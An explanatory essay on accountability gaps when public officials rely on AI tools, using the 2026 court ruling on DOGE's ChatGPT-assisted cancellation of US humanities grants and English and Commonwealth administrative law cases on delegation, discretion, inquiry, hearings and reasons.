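# Accountability gaps when people and AI systems make decisions together

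## What is an accountability gap, and why does accuracy not close it?

Governments, hospitals, police forces and companies use AI systems to help make decisions about people. A system may score a visa application, draft a letter that refuses a benefit, or summarise a patient's history, and a person then signs the result. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, described automated decision-making as already prevalent in many areas of public administration. Automation is attractive because it is fast, cuts labour costs, and can be more accurate than a human official.

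A decision has an *accountability gap* when nobody can show that the required person made it on the required grounds and can answer for it. A signature alone does not prove that anyone made the decision. The gap can exist even when the AI output is correct.

Some writers use the phrase more loosely. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses it for uncertainty about who is responsible when a team of people and AI systems succeeds or fails. Philosophers write of "responsibility gaps" when a machine does harm and no human seems to deserve the blame. The practical advantage of the narrower definition is that an auditor or a judge can test it against a single file.

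### Answering to somebody

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a deliberately narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

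Much of what is called accountability fails this test. An agency that publishes how its algorithm works is being transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the agency published. Consultation does not qualify either, because it happens before the decision and accountability involves examining conduct afterwards. Consequences must be possible, but the forum does not have to punish anyone, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity.

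Software cannot be the actor in this relationship because it has no career to lose and no money to pay a fine. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for managing teams that mix people and AI tools, also takes the view that nobody can hold an AI system accountable in any meaningful organisational or legal sense. So the actor has to be a person or an organisation, and they have to explain their own conduct. An official who only pressed "approve" in a case has very little conduct to justify, however well they understand the tool.

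Long before AI, outsiders struggled to work out who had contributed what to a large organisation's decisions, because so many people were involved. This is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An AI tool adds more contributors, including the company that built it and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The deployer's staff may have chosen the settings that produced a given result.

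### Three failures

A *decision workflow* is the sequence of steps, carried out by people and software, that leads from the facts of a case to a decision that takes effect. The *signatory*, the person in whose name the organisation issues the decision, comes near the end. An accountability gap can arise in three ways during this workflow.

*Sole reliance* means adopting an AI output as the decision without weighing anything else. For example, a housing officer might place an applicant on the waiting list according to an AI priority score, without opening the doctor's letter in the file. One common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than the case needs. Ahmed and colleagues connect this bias to the fluent, confident and apparently objective style of AI outputs. A heavy workload can produce the same behaviour, even in an officer who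 does not trust the tool.

Unreviewed AI outputs in records are harder to spot. For example, an AI tool might write up a social worker's home visit. The summary goes into the case file unread, and a year later a different official relies on it as established fact. That official may conscientiously weigh everything in the file, but part of it has no human author, and nobody knows which part. A *provenance record* would help by stating which parts of a document an AI system produced, from what input, and who checked them. Bara argues that organisations tend to give AI text less scrutiny than it needs because it looks polished.

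The remaining failure is a mismatch between formal and exercised authority. *Formal authority* is the power to decide that a law, contract or organisation chart assigns to someone. *Exercised authority* is the power a person or system has in practice to settle the outcome. For example, a director who must approve every redundancy might receive a ranked list of 60 names an hour before the deadline, from a tool whose cut-off an analyst set the week before. The director signs, but the analyst and the tool have already settled who will lose their jobs.

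*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes this pattern in research teams, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having any right to approve it. According to the paper, human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upwards. An approval step is a *token review* if the reviewer does not examine the case or could not change the result. Its opposite in law is *meaningful human involvement*, the standard that human review must meet for a decision not to count as solely automated.

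The failures can occur separately, though they also combine, as they did in the cancellation of US humanities grants.

### Two hundred correct refusals

Suppose a benefits office has a tool that reads each claim and drafts a decision letter with reasons. One official holds the legal power to refuse claims. The rules require some judgement, such as whether a claimant had good cause for missing an appointment, and claimants may send in a statement of their side. The official signs 200 refusals a day. In an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 2.4 minutes to open each file, read the statement, compare it with the draft and sign. Instead, the official glances at the name and signs. Months later, a panel of experts reworks one day's 200 files from scratch and agrees with every refusal.

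One of those claimants had written to say that a hospital stay caused the missed appointment. The refusal was still right, because the claimant's savings exceeded the limit. But although the tool may have processed the letter, no person responsible for the claim considered whether it changed anything.

No one can give the reasons actually used, either. The refusal letter may give good reasons, but they do not record why the official refused the claim, since the official's only reason was that the draft existed. They may not record what drove the tool's recommendation either, because software can generate a plausible justification separately from the calculation behind the result. The law firm Wiggin, in a summary of a Law Commission paper on AI, explains that this is a problem for public bodies because they have to show that they took only relevant factors into account. They cannot rule out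 irrelevant factors if nobody can know what went into an output. The office could ask someone to write better reasons once a claimant complains, but Sales notes that courts have shown marked resistance to new reasons that officials supply after the event.

Nobody with the power to refuse these claims decided to refuse them. The official had that power but did not use it. The outcomes were determined by the tool and whoever configured it, without that power.

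These omissions correspond closely to the ordinary demands of English administrative law that Sales lists. A decision-maker must hear from the right people, take account of only the right considerations and all of them, give reasons in some circumstances, and not delegate a discretion that belongs to the decision-maker. It is less clear that all 200 refusals are unlawful, because English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and a person has less to weigh when a rule leaves nothing to judge, such as a requirement that the claimant be eighteen.

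The law is also unsettled on the more basic question of whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, lists this question as unanswered in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). It says public law developed to hold human officials to account. New Zealand's government has also ordered a review, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) defines the subject to include technology that only assists a decision. That definition would cover an office like this one, where a human signs everything.

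Suppose a tribunal summons the official. Most of what Bovens requires is in place, because a forum exists, the official has to appear, and consequences may follow. When asked about claim 137, the official can describe the tool and read the letter aloud, but cannot justify a judgement on the claim because none was made.

This would not show up in the office's statistics. Its *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes, is zero, but it would also be zero if a diligent official read every file and found the tool right each time. Both accuracy and override rate would be the same in the office with the gap and the office without it.

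### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of outcomes, across many cases, that match the right answer. It helps a department choose a tool but is less useful to a claimant. If the tool had been right 98 per cent of the time, four of the day's 200 refusals would have been wrong, and nobody could tell from the percentage which four. The official who signs the refusals could not tell either, since the expert panel established only months later that all 200 were correct.

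Procedural law, by contrast, concerns how a decision-maker reached each decision. In *judicial review*, a court examines whether a public body made a decision lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's public guide, *Judicial review*, explains that the court will not substitute its own idea of the correct answer, and that the public body may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Sales points out, however, that a court can also reject a decision outside the range of reasonable responses, which requires some attention to the outcome. Still, Bovens notes that the literature distinguishes accountability for procedure from accountability for product, and an accuracy rate is evidence about the product.

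Procedures can serve purposes other than producing right answers, so an accurate tool does not necessarily make them redundant. Courts have dealt with a version of this issue in cases unrelated to AI. Three prisoners challenged Parole Board decisions, made from documents alone, to refuse them release or a move to open conditions. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the failure to offer oral hearings breached the duty of fairness, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reported. One of the three won his appeal even though he had by then received a hearing and been refused release. Lord Reed, quoted in *R on the application of Brockie v Parole Board* (2025), explained that a hearing both helps the board decide and reflects a prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in an important decision, provided the prisoner has something useful to contribute.

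American law takes a similar position. In the US Supreme Court case *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a Chicago school had suspended a pupil after the principal saw him with what smelled like a marijuana cigarette. School staff met the family to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had been smoking. The Court held that the right to a fair procedure does not depend on the merits of a person's case, so even a pupil who deserved the suspension had a claim. Without proof of actual injury, however, he could recover only nominal damages. The sceptic is therefore partly right, since a person who proves the procedure was unfair may still recover almost nothing if the outcome was right.

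People's willingness to accept decisions is a separate issue. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people want to know what gives someone the right to exercise power over them, and that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to those who cannot find out why a system acted. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that can recommend the same proportion of applicants from each group while giving none of them a way to correct its results. Conversely, an open and user-friendly process does not excuse results that disadvantage one group for years.

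Accuracy still matters a great deal, and many offices never met the ideal of the careful human decision-maker. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) states that "Human review has deep problems". If one adjudicator among thousands has an idiosyncratic bias, correcting a single decision on appeal does little for everyone else in the queue, whereas an AI tool at the first stage could raise the standard throughout. It could also make it easier to tell each claimant what evidence was missing. Sales adds that applying rules consistently removes caprice, and that developers can build systems to leave a good audit trail. A claimant might sensibly prefer an accurate tool with a token reviewer to an exhausted official with a high error rate, which is a reason to use such tools. But accuracy does not supply the missing decision-maker, because an audit trail only helps if someone with authority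 reads it and takes responsibility for the result.

### How gaps come to light

In practice, errors often expose the gap. A claimant who was correctly refused has little reason to complain and, on the authorities above, little to gain from it. But if the refusal letter cites a rule that does not exist, the claimant will want to know who wrote it and may find no one who did. Bara makes the same observation about workplaces, where unreviewed output goes unnoticed until its consequences appear.

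People with a grievance may never learn that AI played a part in the decision. Research presented on *What we do*, a page from the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, found that people cannot scrutinise or challenge decisions affecting their rights because the existing ways to find out how public bodies use AI are inadequate. When disputes do arise, a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation reports that very few UK cases about AI in administration have reached a full judicial decision.

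The known cases of accountability gaps are a skewed sample, because most involve decisions that were wrong as well as unaccountable. We can't tell from them how many gaps lie behind correct decisions, and it is easy to mistake the error for the whole problem. An organisation that responds to such a case by buying a more accurate tool will probably make fewer mistakes, but it will also have fewer chances to discover that no official is deciding its cases.

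## How did all three failures occur in the cancellation of US humanities grants?

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museum projects in the humanities. Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued, as did the Authors Guild, which represents writers, and seven people who had lost their grants. On 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled for them without a trial because it found no genuine dispute about the important facts. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon described the cancellations as the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

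The lawsuit brought out emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so the decision workflow is visible almost step by step.

### How the NEH awards and ends grants

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The chairperson cannot approve or reject an application before receiving a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, unless the grant is small or the council takes unreasonably long. The council consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens, and its recommendation does not bind the chairperson. In practice, expert panels assess the proposals and staff make their own recommendations before the council does. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving NEH official, testified that chairs accept the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

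Those rules cover how grants are awarded. Congress set fewer rules for what happens afterwards, and McMahon accepted that the chairperson need not consult the council every time the agency enforces the terms of a grant. But the Act allows penalties only if the chairperson finds that a particular grantee has failed to do what the money was for. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in roughly two decades at the agency, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had not kept to the terms.

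### From spreadsheet to cancellation list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection with those subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

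On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created by executive order. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience of government or of administering grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

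Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". Fox did not define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at project websites.

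Almost anything can relate "at all" to DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, with the explanation that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans".

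Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to produce the final lists of about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

### "It's your decision"

Michael McDonald, the acting chair, had formal authority over the grants. Fox sent him the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

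On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a "time pressure tactic". McDonald replied on 1 April, defending some of the grants. He argued that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the spreadsheet itself made clear that it had no DEI component, but added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

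Fox drafted the termination letters and sent them from an email account outside the agency. McDonald allowed DOGE to use his name, and DOGE staff typed his signature. One version of the letter said that the grantee's project no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with the grant's terms. Yet DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms. The letter did not mention DEI, the criterion DOGE had applied to most of the grants.

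McDonald, the official who had to answer for the cancellations, could not explain to lawyers under oath why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. When they showed him the rationale for cancelling a project to digitise antique books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to "inclusivity", he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

### Where each failure occurred

The mismatch of authority is the clearest of the three failures. McDonald had the legal power to decide but could only make suggestions, while two officials with no legal power over the grants made the decisions. Even Trump's orders left cancellations to agency heads and gave DOGE an advisory role.

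The unreviewed output was ChatGPT's rationales in the "DEI Rationale" column. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether any of them made sense. In the final lists, the rationales appeared beside the work of the agency's own staff. McDonald read enough of them to have doubts, but he had no way of knowing that a chatbot had written them from only a short description.

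The use of ChatGPT stayed hidden well into the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of the decision, none of which showed that anyone had used an AI tool. In December 2025 the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The later evidence mattered to the case. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained it, McMahon ruled that they had not shown they were likely to win on the claim that DOGE lacked authority, but they won on that claim ten months later. A provenance record would have shown from the start where the rationales came from.

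Sole reliance is harder to judge. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any case in which he had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list. So for a project that the staff had rated N/A, a "Yes" from ChatGPT seems to have been enough to cancel the grant.

A "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection, however. DOGE labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled several hundred more without that label. McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate", with as few Biden-era grants left as possible. For much of the list, ChatGPT probably supplied reasons for cancellations that people already wanted to make. Its answers were still the only recorded grounds for cancelling many individual projects' funding.

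### What the court decided, and what it left alone

McMahon held that the mass cancellation was unlawful on three grounds:

- It violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government had cancelled grants because it associated them with DEI, which the court treated as a viewpoint, or with the Biden administration. NEH grants fund private expression and not the government's own message, so the government could not withdraw them for those reasons.
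- It violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for cancelling grants.
- It was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of those who did it. Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants, and an executive order could not supply it. McDonald's signature "did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision".

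The court declared that the cancellations had no legal effect, ordered the government to withdraw the letters, and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. It did not order immediate payment. The NEH may still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant.

McMahon was scathing about how Fox had used ChatGPT, but did not hold that an agency may never use such a tool to sort grants or suggest reasons. Neither the declaration nor the injunction mentions AI, so some accounts are wrong to present the ruling as a ban on the government's use of AI.

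The plaintiffs came closest to raising that question when they claimed that DOGE had acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk without considering them individually. They brought this claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on judicial review of federal agencies. The court did not decide it because the plaintiffs had already won everything they could gain from it. The case therefore settles little about how the general US rules on reasoned decisions apply to AI.

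### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's own

Government lawyers argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of citations invented by AI and then blames the software.

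Fox had also defended some of ChatGPT's labels under oath, which made it difficult to present them as a machine's mistake. One cancelled grant supported a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Fox testified that ChatGPT had classified it correctly, because the film focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

The court held that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". On this reasoning, an agency whose staff act on AI output without reading it has still adopted it, so showing that they never checked it does not help the agency's case.

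This rule makes the government as a whole responsible for the labels, but it does not identify an official with the power to decide. The court could therefore hold the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers and also find that nobody with authority had made the decision. An agency that accepts full responsibility for its AI tools can still have an accountability gap.

### What accurate labels would have changed

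The ruling that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants does not depend on AI. It would still apply if ChatGPT had labelled every grant perfectly, or if Fox had read every application himself without using ChatGPT.

The free speech ruling does not depend on accuracy either. The government argued that the court would have to examine grants one by one to see whether each concerned DEI. McMahon replied that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because DOGE cancelled grants once they were labelled as DEI. A better classifier would have found the disfavoured viewpoints more reliably. It might have cleared the Dutch colonial house of links to DEI, but DOGE could still have cancelled that grant because it dated from the Biden years.

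Both constitutional rulings depended on the content of the criterion. If Fox had asked ChatGPT which grantees were late with their financial reports, neither ruling would have followed from its answers, even if some were wrong.

The equal protection ruling rests most heavily on the content of ChatGPT's answers. The court found hundreds of cases in which the rationale showed that ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black people were the victims of mass violence after the Civil War. Fox agreed with ChatGPT's answer because "It's focused on a singular race". Without such rationales, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case, based mainly on Fox's keyword searches and testimony.

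If McDonald had studied the grants and chosen for himself, the plaintiffs could not have complained that DOGE had taken over his role. But cancelling them on the same grounds would still have been unconstitutional. It is also unclear how far a chairperson could go in cancelling grants to suit new priorities, since the federal regulation allows this only "to the extent authorized by law".

### The government's defence and the appeal

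The government first argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, claims for money under a contract with the United States generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government characterised the dispute as contractual. It relied on two emergency orders the Supreme Court issued in 2025. In one, about medical research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote and concluded that the district court probably lacked jurisdiction over the cancellations themselves.

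McMahon distinguished those orders because they dealt with claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The humanities plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's powers, and the Court of Federal Claims could not have granted the injunction they wanted. McMahon acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not resolved which court was the proper forum, so this looks like one of the more vulnerable parts of the ruling.

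The government maintained that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had decided, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". A judge normally has to leave a real conflict of evidence for trial, but McMahon found that the documents contradicted McDonald's claim so thoroughly that no real conflict remained. The documents included McDonald's own email and a message in which the NEH's director of research programmes told a grantee that "this was not an agency decision".

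The government also argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech, and that a new administration may pursue its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste. The court agreed that an administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, among other subjects, and DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation. There was also no evidence that DOGE had compared the projects' merits.

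The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August the district court ordered that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be set aside for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees, instead of the 15 per cent they had requested. The case was still open when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket in late August. The appeal covers the equal protection ruling, among other issues, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

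The scholarly associations have a separate appeal in the same court, which concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument in that appeal.

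## When does relying on AI make an official's decision unlawful?

The two men who chose which humanities grants to cancel had no legal power over those grants, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Usually the official who signs a decision does have the power to make it, and the legal question is how much of the work an AI system did. Officials may take advice from software or colleagues. Relying on AI becomes unlawful when it replaces something the law requires of the official, such as making up their own mind, gathering enough information, listening to the person affected or giving their real reasons.

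English judges developed the tests for these failings in cases about human advisers and subordinates and have rarely had to apply them to AI, so any account of how they apply to AI is partly a prediction. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) told government lawyers that a public body should first ask whether it has the power to decide by automated means. He expected little difficulty where AI helps an official who is actively deciding, and more where a human supervises the system but takes no part in individual cases.

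### Delegating the decision

When a statute names who must make a decision, that person generally cannot pass it to someone else. A court asks whether the named person, or someone the law allows to act for them, actually made the decision.

Ministers could never personally take every decision that statutes assign to them. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the wartime government had requisitioned a factory under a minister's power, and the owners objected that only an official had signed the order. The Court of Appeal ruled against them. Under the Carltona principle, as the UK Supreme Court has summarised it, responsible officials normally exercise a minister's powers on the minister's authority.

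Whether the Carltona principle extends to software depends on why it applies to officials. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*, an essay on Carltona and algorithms, that an official acts as the minister's "alter ego". The official's decision is therefore the minister's own, and strictly the minister has not delegated anything. The principle concerns *responsible* officials, whom a minister can question, correct and discipline. Software cannot answer for its conduct in that way, although one could argue that a department's computer is just as much a part of the minister's machinery. Sales warns public bodies not to assume that Carltona covers an automated system, or that a statutory permission to delegate to a person covers a machine.

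The principle has limits even when only people are involved. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), a junior minister had ordered the detention of a terrorism suspect under a power that legislation gave to the Secretary of State. The UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, so the order was invalid and the man's detention and later convictions were unlawful, as UKSC Blog reported. The judges did not need to decide whether the suspicion against him was justified. Parliament passed provisions in 2023 to reverse the ruling retrospectively, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament’s reversal of the Supreme Court’s judgment in R v Adams*.

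Legislation can settle in advance whether officials may rely on AI. Some New Zealand statutes allow particular agencies to use "automated electronic systems" for decisions, but the law firm Simpson Grierson points out that this leaves doubt about agencies whose statutes don't mention such systems.

Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the English rule against delegation has become so permissive that courts will struggle to adapt it to algorithms. Judges who have let ministers hand so much to officials may find it hard to explain why software is different. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because an official who signs whatever the tool recommends has not formally delegated anything. A claimant challenging such a decision will probably do better with the next ground.

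### Refusing to exercise discretion

An official with a discretion has to use it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed public authorities to follow a general policy as long as they do not refuse to listen to someone with something new to say. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "fettering" a discretion. Officials also act unlawfully if they let somebody else dictate the result. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

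AI makes both mistakes easier to make. Suppose a housing tool ranks applicants by income, family size and medical need, and one applicant is hiding from a violent former partner. If the official replies that the system has no field for that, the official has refused to listen. Sales also doubts that AI is well suited, at least for now, to judgements such as whether a person is "of good character".

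He suggests that using an automated tool could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that they exercised meaningful rather than token oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The official who signs 200 refusals a day would fail at least the first and last of these conditions, even though every refusal was correct.

An official can also break the rule on relevant and irrelevant considerations by looking only at a score or by using it for a purpose its designers never intended. For example, a model may be useful for choosing which benefit claims to examine more closely, but its score is poor evidence that a particular claimant is lying.

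Consistency still has value, and Sales notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes held that people are entitled to have their applications decided under the government's own policy. The danger is greatest where the policy needs exceptions.

### Failing to inquire

An official may think hard about a case and still know too little to decide it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies to AI a duty from *Tameside* (1977), a House of Lords case about schools. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

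Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State had not, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Later cases made this duty fairly easy to satisfy. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court said that the public authority decides what to investigate and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. This is the ordinary irrationality standard, known as *Wednesbury* after a 1940s case. However, the Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have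 the relevant information.

Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the information a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, it should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The authority would have to find out more, but the threshold for a court to intervene would stay the same.

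The Home Office once used a tool that gave visa applications risk ratings. The difference between Craig's and Huq's approaches would matter if an officer refused a visa largely because of a high rating, and the department had tested the tool only once, two years earlier, on a different mix of applicants. Both would agree that the tool's reliability was a proper subject of inquiry. On Huq's approach, the applicant would still have to show that no reasonable department could have been satisfied with the old test. A judge following Craig could ask more directly whether one old test was good enough for a decision of that importance.

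Huq is persuasive about what officials need to find out, and the change requires no new doctrine. But it does not fully meet Craig's concern about how closely judges will look. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, a department with little test evidence on file might well survive a challenge. Sales seems open to either route. He suggests that the *Tameside* duty could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias, but also mentions that courts could adjust the standard of review to the opacity of the system.

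As for what officials should know about a tool, Sales lists four matters:

- whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in live use
- how much weight to give to factors the algorithm leaves out
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

No caseworker could work all this out alone. The department could more realistically test the tool and tell staff where it tends to go wrong. Claimants will rarely know what testing the department did, so Sales proposes that courts could require the authority to explain how the system works where there are signs of a systemic problem.

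### Failing to hear the person

A fair procedure often gives the person affected a chance to put their case, in writing or at an oral hearing. How much fairness requires depends on the decision. The chance is of little use to the person if the decision-maker never learns what they said.

Simpson Grierson gives the example of someone who writes a 30-page submission and expects a human to read all of it, not a computer's summary. Using a summary is not necessarily unfair, since civil servants have always condensed documents for ministers. It becomes a problem when the summary leaves out the point that mattered. An AI summary might reduce a claimant's account of a week in hospital to "cites health reasons", and an official who reads nothing else has no way to notice the omission.

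Even a perfect summary may not be enough where taking part matters in itself, as in the Parole Board cases. Software that passes on what a person said cannot give that person what Sales describes as the experience of being listened to by another human being. That experience matters less in a consultation with 40,000 responses, since without software there may be no one to read most of them closely.

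People also need to know what information to respond to, because an applicant who does not know that an official used a risk score cannot explain why it is misleading.

### Failing to give the real reasons

When English law requires an official to give reasons, for instance under a statute or because the decision resembles a court's, the reasons must be the official's own. In *Doody* (1994), the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets how long a prisoner must serve has to show "how his mind is working".

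A letter drafted by AI may be clear, relevant and legally sound without meeting the requirement to give the official's own reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate, and whether it is lawful or moral for generative AI to make justifications so easy to produce. Officials have long signed letters drafted by their juniors, so using a draft cannot in itself be the problem. An official who studies the file, agrees with the draft and signs it has adopted its reasons, but the letter would look identical if the official had signed it unread and adopted none of them.

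Courts are usually reluctant to accept reasons given after a decision. Sales thinks they could relax this somewhat for automated systems, which often cannot give reasons at the time, provided that judges look carefully at any case in which the responsible official cannot explain the result. Public authorities in England also owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the relevant facts and their reasoning even when these damage their case. An honest account of that reasoning would have to include the AI tool's part in it.

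### When an unread letter is not a decision

In two cases involving ordinary software rather than AI, courts in Australia and New Zealand have faced the more basic question of whether a computer's output counts as an official act at all.

Joseph Pintarich, the taxpayer in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer entered some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, which the officer never read. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office later pursued him for more interest.

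All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was therefore not a decision, since the officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

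Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the legal idea of a decision cannot stay fixed while technology changes how agencies decide. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. The High Court of Australia refused permission for a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article about the case, argues, like Justice Kerr, for a more flexible and modern meaning of "decision".

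The majority's rule could help a claimant whose claim was refused without anyone considering it, who could argue that the office has still not decided the claim and must now do so. But it could also let an office take back an approval that somebody has already relied on, because its own staff did not read what they sent. The majority thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this in 2018, and his doubt looks better founded now that AI tools draft so much official correspondence. Pintarich might have had better arguments in contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a promise that another person has relied on, but his lawyers raised them only on appeal and the court refused to hear them.

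In New Zealand's *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), Ministry of Justice software had produced a report of a man's convictions that gave the sentencing dates instead of the conviction dates. The lower court had held that generating the report was "essentially mechanical", so there was nothing to review. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the ministry ran the system, was responsible for its accuracy, and was exercising public power when it produced the report. Review was therefore available, but how far it should go remained open.

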